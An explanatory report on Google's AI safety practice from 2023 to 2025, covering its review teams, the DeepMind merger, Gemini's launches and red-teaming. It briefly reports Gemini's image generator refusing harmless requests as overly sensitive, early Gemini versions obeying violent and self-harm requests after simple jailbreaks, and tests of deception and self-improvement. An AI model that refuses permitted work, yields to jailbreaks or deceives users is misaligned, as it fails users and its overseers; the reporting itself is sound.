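# Google's AI safety practice from the ChatGPT "code red" to parity with its rivals, 2023 to 2025

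## How Google reviewed AI products before ChatGPT

Google's AI safety practice consists of the reviews, tests, release decisions and published reports it uses to find, limit and disclose the harms of its AI models. That practice came under new pressure on 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to the general public. Google had no comparable product on offer. By spring 2025, its Gemini models ranked among the best available. Comparing how Google handled safety while it trailed its rivals with how it did so after catching up is a useful test of the common fear that companies in an AI race cut corners on safety because they are losing. The way Google reviewed its AI products before ChatGPT provides the baseline for that test.

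### A research leader without a chatbot

Google had little catching up to do in AI research. In 2017 a Google team published the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all of today's large language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text). MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) noted that the same design underlies OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 and Google's BERT, which by then helped to run Google's search engine. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two separate AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. By 2022 Google also had LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but outsiders could try it only through AI Test Kitchen, an online space for experiments.

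Google's leaders have since given different explanations for why the company had not released a chatbot before ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway, but that it had not yet reached the point where "people would've been okay with Google putting out that product" (Fortune, 2025). The co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, Brin (2025) said that Google "for sure messed up" by underinvesting after the Transformer paper. He added that Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things (reprinted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). Both men were speaking with hindsight, but they agree that Google held back partly for fear of what a chatbot would say in its name.

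### The AI Principles and the people who applied them

The rules Google applied to AI products in 2022 originated in a staff revolt. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google developed AI to assess drone footage for the military, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. On 7 June 2018 Pichai published the AI Principles, which Google called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Their seven objectives were that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available only for uses that accord with the principles. Google also listed four things it would not pursue: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally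 accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Google revised the principles in 2025.

Google's 2018 AI Principles mostly call for weighing benefits against risks. Google committed to proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", and even its ban on harmful technology allowed exceptions where benefits substantially outweighed risks. The principles' effect therefore depended heavily on who made these judgments.

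Google's central review team, Responsible Innovation, was founded in 2018 with half a dozen full-time staff, according to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes the steps. A team asks for advice, or the reviewers pick a project from a pipeline of papers and product ideas. The reviewers work out which principles apply, estimate the scale of the benefits and harms, and consult earlier decisions as precedents. Then they decide whether Google should pursue the project, and recommend tests and fixes. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) defines risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also had to count the harm of not launching, for instance when a diagnostic tool never reaches the doctors who could use it. Most reviews in 2022 ended in approval, provided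 the team took the reviewers' suggestions.

Responsible Innovation was the middle of three tiers. The privacy, user-experience and trust-and-safety specialists inside each product team formed the tier below. Committees for particular businesses, such as health and Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, were on the same tier as Responsible Innovation. The top tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating committee of senior product, research and business executives that took the hardest cases and could set policy for the whole company.

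Google's reviews sometimes stopped or delayed AI work. Google Cloud paused its custom AI work on creditworthiness because the results might disadvantage people by gender or race. LaMDA went through eleven reviews, and in 2022 the executive council chose further testing and guardrails over a faster route to market. These examples come from Google's own reports, which naturally present the review system at its best, so they show that reviewers could refuse a project but not how often they did.

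Google documented its review of Imagen, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, more fully than any other. Reviewers feared deepfakes, violent images and pornography, so Google at first blocked all pictures of people, even for its own staff. Staff complained that other companies' models could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces, checked that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones, and relaxed the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still declined to release the model in 2022 because preliminary tests found a bias towards lighter skin, and towards Western gender stereotypes in pictures of people at work. Comparison with rivals had therefore loosened a restriction on internal testing before ChatGPT existed, but it had not led Google to release the model.

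### What a team had to do, and what it could skip

Product teams could often go without an ethics review if they didn't request one. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, cites two employees who said that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers and Google Cloud's process for its own products and customer deals. AI research in delicate areas such as biometrics, identity features and children also had to undergo a "sensitive topics" review by Responsible Innovation, which Jen Gennai headed. Consistent with the employees' account, Google said that any team "can request" advice and that it "encouraged" employees to take part.

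Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI research division, told Tech Brew for *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) that product organisations were not required to get reviews from his division. He said his colleagues had to persuade product teams that ethics would make the product better, and teams that were not persuaded went ahead without a review. He thought YouTube and Safe Search, which hear from customers when things go wrong, were exceptions.

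In 2021 the executive council ruled that research on large language models could continue "cautiously" but that Google should not launch any without a full AI Principles review. On paper, this made review compulsory for a chatbot. The ruling did not give the reviewers a veto, because hard cases went back to the council's executives.

Google also scored products' readiness for release in several categories. According to the Bloomberg investigation, engineers had to reach 100 per cent on child safety. In other categories, such as fairness (the company's term for reducing bias), the pass mark was a matter of judgement, so it could change without anyone rewriting a rule.

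### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

Google's research on the ethics of AI was separate from its product reviews. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell did this research as joint leaders of the Ethical AI team within Google Brain. In late 2020 Gebru, several Google colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington submitted a paper on the dangers of large language models to a conference. According to MIT Technology Review, which obtained a draft, the paper raised four concerns: the energy and money used in training; training text too vast to audit for racist and sexist language; research effort diverted from systems that might achieve real understanding; and fluent output that makes it easy to fool people.

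Google asked for the paper's withdrawal, and on 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, disputed this. He wrote to staff that the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased, that internal reviewers had been given one day to assess it, and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru replied that managers had dismissed her immediately over a message they considered "inconsistent with the duties of a manager". Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, cast doubt on Dean's explanation, saying that internal reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

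Mitchell's case is less clear. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that she had used automated software to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked her out of its network, then dismissed her on 19 February 2021. In a statement printed in full in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company cited breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents and other employees' private data. Many employers would dismiss someone on those grounds, though Google may also have had other reasons.

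Reuters meanwhile found a wider pattern. Techzine's *Google scientists told to portray AI only in a positive light* reports that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review for research papers that year, and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

Google responded by merging its scattered ethics researchers into one organisation under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. In May 2021 she promised to double her team to 200 researchers "in the coming years" but set no deadline, according to *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Kanebridge News. Google's report for 2021 described the team as "growing to 200". A year after the promise, Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", and Google would not give figures.

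More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the two departures were a turning point. One said that managers had discouraged work on fairness and even marked it down in a performance review. This began well before ChatGPT, so the race that followed cannot have caused it. Google already had a business interest, since the disputed paper criticised a technology it was using in search. Yet after pushing out a leading critic of large language models, Google kept its own conversational model from the general public for the next two years. Its treatment of ethics researchers and its readiness to release products were separate matters, at least until the end of 2022.

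### Two meanings of safety

Gebru's team worked on harms from ordinary use of a product, such as false answers, biased answers and dangerous advice. Another line of safety work concerns severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or one that escapes its developers' control. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) treats the two separately, with content-safety policies for matters like child safety, sexual content and medical information, and a framework for cyberattacks, manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

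The checks also differ. For everyday harms, a developer wants to know how often a model answers ordinary questions badly. For severe risks, it wants to know the most that a determined expert could get out of the model, because one success may be enough to cause severe harm. Greater accuracy may make a chatbot more dangerous, since one that muddles simple facts may be too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

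Before 2023, Google's published reviews dealt almost entirely with everyday risks. Reviewers of LaMDA asked about fairness, factual accuracy and users' tendency to think of the model as a person. The weapons clause in the AI Principles restricted what Google itself would design or deploy, and the closest thing to a rule on misuse was a promise to consider how easily others could adapt a technology for harmful uses. Some people in the field distrust the emphasis on severe risks, and told Bloomberg's reporters that talk of uncontrollable future AI serves as marketing and distracts from harms already happening.

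### Model cards and red-teaming

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model to state its uses, limits and test results. The idea came from Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which listed Gebru last of nine authors, proposed records of one to two pages and was presented at a conference in January 2019. Its template has nine sections, covering basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats, among other things. Its distinctive requirement was that results be broken down by group, including combinations such as age and race together, since an average can hide a system's failures on darker-skinned women. The paper works through two examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

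Both examples are narrow tools with one task each, which became a difficulty. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the template predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations or risk assessments. A developer can fill in every section and still publish nothing on whether its model could help with a cyberattack. The 2018 paper is clearer on timing, calling for cards to *accompany* released models. Google had adopted the format by 2022, when it described data and model cards as the consistent outcome of its reviews of datasets and models and compared them to nutrition labels. It published a model card for its large language model PaLM.

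In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. Google's *Progress Report* describes it as a search for risks that standard evaluations might miss. A fixed test can estimate how often a known failure occurs, while a red team looks for failures nobody has listed yet. Its success depends on who the testers are and how long they have, and finding no failures does not prove that the model has none. In 2022 Google's testers were mostly its own employees, with help from outside vendors. They included a group of volunteer advisers that grew from 75 to 423 in a year.

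### Ahead or behind in what

Race position is how a developer's best released model and products compare with its rivals' at a given date. Observers judge it by several measures, and a developer can be near the top on one and well down on another. In blind user rankings, visitors to a website see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. The votes show which answers people prefer, and those aren't always correct. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. They are easy to compare, but the questions may have appeared in a model's training data. User numbers mainly reflect business success and are the weakest of the three measures of model quality. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 Pichai told staff the Gemini app had strong momentum but still needed to "close the gap".

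At the end of 2022, Google's chatbots scored close to zero on all of these measures, because each measure depends on a model that people outside the company can use or test, which ruled out LaMDA. Some of Google's lag was therefore its own choice, and it could make up that part quickly, without new research, by lowering its standard for release.

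## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023, a month after opening its chatbot Bard to the public, Google combined its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into one unit called Google DeepMind. Google Brain had belonged to Google Research, the company's general research division. DeepMind was a London laboratory, founded in 2010, which Google bought in 2014 and for years left largely to run itself. The new unit became responsible for building Google's main models. Over the following eighteen months, Google also moved many of the people who checked those models, which changed who could delay a release.

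### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When DeepMind's founders sold their company, they made Google promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used it. That board met only once, and Google's AI Principles soon took its place.

DeepMind's managers then asked for a more independent legal structure. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), the options in the talks included a partial spin-off and a legal form used by non-profit groups. Alphabet ended the talks in late April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

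The merger reduced DeepMind's formal independence less than it might seem, because Google's executives already had final authority. But in 2023 DeepMind did lose its distance from Google's products. Until then it had been known for research such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and it had no consumer chatbot to ship, so it lost little by being cautious about releases.

### The reasons Google gave, and who led what

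Speed was the main reason given in both announcements. In Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*, Sundar Pichai told staff that AI was advancing faster than ever, and that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress". He also wrote that the new unit would help Google build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", but he named no new review, test or safety team. In *Announcing Google DeepMind* (2023), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, asked for "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. Bloomberg reporters Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

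DeepMind's people took most of the senior posts. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged unit, in charge of Google's most capable general models. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind veteran, ran research and led a new Scientific Board that oversaw its direction. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, reported to Kavukcuoglu. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of the most important technical projects. The first was a series of models that could handle images and other media as well as text, which became Gemini. Hassabis also added Eli Collins, a vice president of product, to his leadership team.

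The ethics researchers in Responsible AI stayed in Google Research under James Manyika, so the people building Gemini and the people studying the social harms of such models answered to different executives. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis named anyone who could stop a release. On paper, the existing system still applied, under which the Responsible Innovation team conducted reviews and hard cases went to the executive council.

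### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

In January 2024, less than a year after the merger, Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team after the departure of the team's founder, Jen Gennai. The team had evaluated Bard before its launch. Google had described its members in *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* as specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice. Many of them moved to Trust and Safety, which handles abuse of Google's products.

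Pichai explained the wider plan in a note to staff that April, *Building for our AI future*. Google had recently moved several responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would now move to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as would all of Google's large-model building. Pichai presented the whole reorganisation as a way to decide and work faster.

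These moves had a reasonable safety case. Pichai said Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, and a standard requirement is harder to skip than the largely voluntary reviews of 2022. Researchers working next to the model builders can also learn about a problem before the model is finished.

The reviewers' task probably became narrower. Gennai's Responsible Innovation team could turn down a project, whereas a trust-and-safety department mostly checks whether a product breaks a content policy. Google (2024) described its new process as four phases, Research, Design, Govern and Share, with risk assessment and testing mostly in the last two. Gennai's team had been outside the product groups, but its successors worked either in a large operational department or under the executive responsible for the models.

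### DeepMind's councils and the power to approve

DeepMind had its own review bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, who headed responsibility, assesses research and projects against the AI Principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team does technical research on the same risks, including how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors. DeepMind also wrote the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for severe risks.

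In October 2024 Google moved the Gemini app's team from the division that ran Search and advertising to DeepMind, under Hassabis. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, wrote that this was partly to "enable fast deployment of our new models". Google later moved two more teams into DeepMind, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*. One ran AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, and the other ran the interface developers use to build Gemini into their own software.

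These transfers changed who could settle a disagreement over a release. While the app was in another division, its product managers and the model builders had different bosses, and only Pichai had authority over both. From late 2024 both groups worked for Hassabis, who could delay a launch without negotiating with another division. This gave him more power to act on a safety warning than any reviewer had in 2022, but he would also take the blame if Gemini fell behind.

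The *Progress Report* of February 2026 gives Google's clearest public account of who decides on releases, stating that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". Central risk experts and other forums separately review apps and features built on the models. An AGI Futures Council, drawn from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, advises on long-term risks. So a forum inside the organisation that builds Gemini has the power to refuse a Gemini model. Critics outside Google have objected to this arrangement, though it has the clear advantage over the old one that every model has to pass through the forum.

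### How many people worked on safety

Google has published few staff numbers, and they don't measure the same thing. In 2021, after the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, a spokesman said that Google had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI", according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. He also cited more than 200 publications from the previous year, which suggests that the "hundreds" included many researchers who did not review products.

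In August 2024 Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, who worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, wrote that their team, which studied severe risks, had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. They did not give a headcount. Growth that fast shows that the company was willing to fund this research while it was trying to catch up with its rivals, but not whether safety staff kept pace with the rest of DeepMind, which was also growing, partly by absorbing other teams.

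The most specific headcount, roughly 90, comes from an August 2026 internal email about DeepMind's responsibility team. It covers only one team on one date, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the number of people checking Gemini rose or fell after the merger.

### Limits on publishing research

Before the merger, Google began to restrict what its researchers could publish. The Washington Post reported in May 2023, citing two people with knowledge of a February meeting, that Dean had told his staff there that Google would publish papers only after the research had gone into products. The policy was a sharp break from the openness with which Google had published the Transformer.

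In April 2025 the Financial Times described tighter rules for publishing research at DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considered "strategic" had to wait six months before publication. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Some interviewees said DeepMind had blocked research that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, and one paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear it would look like retaliation.

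DeepMind said it was still committed to research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep publishing. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind did not block papers on security flaws, but gave affected developers time to fix them before publication. That reply addresses the ChatGPT paper but leaves open whether DeepMind suppressed comparisons unflattering to Gemini. This question matters more for the safety record because the public depends on such comparisons to check a company's claims about its own model.

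The delays can also be defended on safety grounds, because a published method for making models more capable is available to everyone, including developers who do less testing than Google. But both newspapers described a commercial motive, and researchers who spoke to the Financial Times said that the rules also applied to work on a model's faults.

Google started holding papers back in February 2023, when it was well behind its rivals. It was still tightening its publication rules around the time Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of the user rankings in spring 2025. A company near the front has more to lose by publishing, so commercial secrecy explains this pattern better than the idea that Google cut corners because it was losing.

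### Did DeepMind take over Google's models, or Google take over DeepMind?

People who see the merger as good for safety argue that it put Google's most important models under the part of the company that took the dangers of advanced AI most seriously. Hassabis had talked about those dangers for years, and he gained control of the models, with colleagues from DeepMind in the key research posts. His laboratory produced Google's framework for severe risks a year later, and its AGI safety team grew quickly.

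The opposite view is that Google pulled a cautious laboratory into its product schedule. Pichai's memos support this view, because in them he justified the 2023 merger, the consolidation of model building in April 2024 and the transfer of the Gemini app that October by the need to move faster. The limits on publishing also support it.

DeepMind's influence did not preserve its old condition about military work, a limit that the laboratory had set for itself and the one its founders had cared about most. In 2024 a group of DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end military users' access to its technology and to create a new body to enforce the ban. Three months later Google had done none of what they asked, four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge not to work on weapons from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement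 with Manyika. Either Hassabis's views had changed or his position no longer let him insist on the old ones.

Work on severe risks, which DeepMind's leaders cared about most, did well after the merger. The people who had worked on everyday harms, such as bias, false answers and the wider social effects of Google's products, lost their separate team and their separate line to the top. This difference largely explains why the merger doesn't fully fit either the view that Google swallowed DeepMind or the view that DeepMind's culture took over Google. If Google had simply swallowed DeepMind, it would have had little reason to let the AGI safety team expand or to publish a framework that might one day delay its own models. If DeepMind's culture had taken over, reviewers would probably have had more independence and researchers more freedom to publish bad news.

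Events in 2026 have strengthened the case that Google absorbed DeepMind. On 5 August Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai, and Dean left the company. Some DeepMind employees saw the changes as a further loss of independence, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). An engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

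Later that month Google announced that it would move DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs, the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. The reorganisation was due in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility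 teams together would give them more influence over safety across its models and products. In 2024 Pichai had moved the ethics researchers into DeepMind for nearly the opposite reason, so that they would be close to the people building the models.

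## The first Gemini launches: the edited demo, the image generator and AI Overviews

The merged laboratory's first big product was Gemini, a family of models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. Over the next six months Google had to explain itself three times, first for a demonstration video edited so heavily that viewers misjudged what Gemini could do, then for a new image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and finally for AI summaries at the top of its search results that presented jokes about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza as advice.

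Google was still behind its rivals during these launches. Gemini 1.0 came in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro for general use, and Ultra, the largest. Only Pro went into Google's chatbot, Bard, on the first day. According to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Pro was best seen as Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the kind of model OpenAI had used for ChatGPT a year earlier. Google's claim to lead the field rested on Ultra, which the public could not yet use. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) said that Ultra had beaten the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with a score of 90.0 per cent.

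### How Google made the demonstration video

Alongside the announcement, Google posted a video in which a person seems to chat with Gemini in front of a camera. The person holds up a rubber duck, shuffles three cups with a ball under one of them and lays out a map of the world. Gemini comments aloud almost immediately. Pichai shared the video on launch day as the best way to understand what Gemini could do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

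For the demo, Google's team filmed the scenes and gave Gemini still frames from the footage with written prompts, which Gemini answered in text. The team later edited these exchanges into a spoken conversation that never took place by adding a voice reading the prompts, cutting the waiting time and shortening the answers.

BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* showed scene by scene how much Gemini's answers depended on written prompts. Gemini could not tell from a still what the duck was made of until Google typed in that it squeaked when squeezed. Google also wrote the rules of the country-guessing game that Gemini seems to invent in the video, and supplied examples of a right and a wrong guess.

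Google had published many of these prompts itself in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog. For the cup trick, the team numbered the positions, set up a notation for where the ball was and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. Alexander Chen, a creative director at Google, admitted that Gemini did not always get this right and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped. Given a picture of a fist alone, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door, but it recognised rock, paper, scissors when the team put all three gestures in one prompt and added "Hint: it's a game."

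Google did not hide its method, since Chen's post went up on the same day as the video. But in the description under the video, Google disclosed only that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". A viewer who read that would reasonably conclude that everything else had happened as shown. According to TechCrunch, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg was the first to report the discrepancy. Google then confirmed to reporters that it had used still frames and text prompts.

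On 11 December Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" because all the prompts and responses were real and Google had disclosed the shortening (Fortune, 2023). Her defence was accurate about the words, but viewers wrongly thought they were watching a model follow live speech and video. Some Google staff also objected. According to The Decoder, one said the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results.

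The video stayed public for another nine months. The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's speed and its handling of voice and video. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed to unlist the video. It no longer appears in search results, but people can still watch it next to the post explaining how Google made it. The division did not rule on whether the claims were misleading.

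The edited demo was a failure of honesty rather than of model safety. Google exaggerated what Gemini could do when it badly wanted to look as if it had caught up, but the editing did not change how the model behaved towards users, and it did not involve skipping a test or concealing a harm. The episode bears on safety indirectly, because the public had to take most of what it knew about Gemini's safety on Google's word. Google let a misleading impression stand in its advertising, which gave people good reason to read its safety reports closely.

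### The delay to Gemini Ultra

Google was more careful with the models. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that they were holding Ultra back to complete "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by people outside the company. Until the checks were done, only selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts would get it. Google released Ultra to the public 64 days later, on 8 February 2024, as part of the Gemini Advanced subscription. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced the release, the end of the Bard name and an updated technical report.

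The original technical report, *Gemini*, by Google's Gemini Team, came out on launch day. Its safety section covers about four pages and mostly describes procedure. Google assessed the likely harms, wrote policies on subjects such as child safety and hate speech, and tested the models against them. The developers ran some of these tests to improve the models. A separate group ran others, known as assurance evaluations, using questions it withheld so that the developers couldn't train the models to pass. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council set targets in key areas, including child safety.

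The launch-day report contained few results, and the clearest concerned factual accuracy. On one of Google's own question sets, Pro gave inaccurate answers 7.9 per cent of the time before training aimed at accuracy and 3.4 per cent afterwards. On questions with no possible answer, the share of responses that acknowledged this rose from zero to about 69 per cent. For harmful text, Google said only that its training had dealt with "a majority" of the cases it had found. The report listed tests for biological, cyber and persuasion risks but gave no results, and Google promised to publish more later.

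Gemini Pro went to Bard users in more than 170 countries and territories. Google published safety results on Pro's accuracy the day it released the model, but published none on severe risks until about two months later. It published the updated report the day it released Ultra.

The updated edition of *Gemini* (2023) has much fuller results. Ultra could solve entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer planning. The models had mixed success at deceiving or influencing volunteers in conversation. Agents built on Gemini were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks they would need to acquire resources or improve themselves. Specialists graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Google concluded that the models were unlikely to supply information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

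Google also reported that simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, worked on early versions. Those versions then complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said it used this finding to improve later versions. The text tests showed that responses on medical advice and harassment still needed work. For Gemini Advanced, 164 Google employees from 24 countries tried to provoke bad answers in more than 1,400 conversations, and tens of thousands of others tried the product internally.

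Outside testing was limited to a small number of independent groups, which had several weeks with a December version of Ultra. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. They could send prompts and read the replies but had no access to the model's internal workings. Google wanted most of the testing to run with its safety filters on, so that testers would see what an ordinary user would see. This is a sensible way to judge a product but a poor way to find the most a determined expert could get out of the model. Google did not name the groups in its report or publish their findings.

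Ultra's delay is the best evidence in this period against the idea that Google cut corners because it was losing. Google kept its strongest model from the public for two months while OpenAI's GPT-4 was on sale. The delay may have hurt Google less than it seems, since it had already received credit for Ultra's benchmark scores and was already offering Pro. Google also used the time to train Ultra further on people's ratings of its answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was for safety.

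### The image generator

On 1 February 2024, a week before Ultra's release, Google added a feature to its chatbot that generated images from written descriptions, including images of people. The feature ran on Imagen 2, a successor to the image model that Google had refused to release in 2022. The testing in the Gemini report would not have covered the feature, because it used a different model and was specific to one product.

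Google did test Imagen 2 before launch. Its *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* described extensive adversarial testing and red-teaming, limits on violent, offensive and sexual content, and filters against pictures of named people. Google also put an invisible watermark on every image generated in its consumer products to show that AI had made it. These measures largely addressed the harms that Google's reviewers had feared in 2022.

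Three weeks after launch, users were sharing Gemini images that inaccurately showed people of various ethnicities in historical settings. Others complained that Gemini would not draw white people at all. On Thursday 22 February, Google stopped the chatbot from making pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong' following widely panned image generator*.

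The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for general requests, such as one for football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those for a particular kind of person or historical setting, and this led to the false pictures. He said the model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

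The tuning countered the kind of bias that had helped keep Google from releasing the first Imagen to the public. Google had this remedy by 2024 but applied it too widely. A tester who asked for a football player and got a varied set of people would have counted that as a success. The fault would appear only in pictures where variety was a mistake, and either nobody asked for those or nobody acted on the results.

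The available accounts suggest that Google reviewed the image generator but did not test it fully. Google added pictures of people only after several internal reviews, but did not test "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results", according to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2024). Sergey Brin told a gathering in San Francisco that the image failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Brin was speaking informally, but as a co-founder he had no reason to make Google look worse than it was.

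Pichai wrote to staff on 27 February that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias and offended users, and called this "completely unacceptable". He promised "structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). In the memo, published in Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, he also said Google would review what had happened and fix it at scale.

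Some of this followed in April, with the standard launch requirements and the wider reorganisation. Pichai also promised broader evaluations of whether responses were accurate, the kind of check the image generator had most needed. Google had broken up its Responsible Innovation team only weeks before the image generator launched. No published account connects the two, but the break-up cannot have made it easier to know who was responsible for the feature.

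Google paused all image generation of people, including the requests that worked, which was a stronger response than a patch. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature came back, but he would not promise that Gemini would never again produce offensive or inaccurate results.

### AI Overviews

Google's third launch brought AI Overviews, short AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary results, to Search, its most important product. Google had offered an earlier form of them since May 2023, and a year later it announced that everyone in the United States would get them. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year.

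Within days people were posting strange answers on social media. The feature gave a serious answer to a question about how many rocks a person should eat, and it suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Some of the worst examples were fake. According to *AI Overviews*, Google's explanation of the episode, the feature never produced the circulating answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy, and depression.

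AI Overviews went wrong in a different way from most chatbots. A chatbot answers mainly from patterns it learned in training, and may make things up. AI Overviews use a customised language model joined to Google's ranking systems, which first find relevant web pages. The model then writes an answer that top results must support. This makes invention less likely, but the answer can still be wrong if it accurately summarises an unreliable page.

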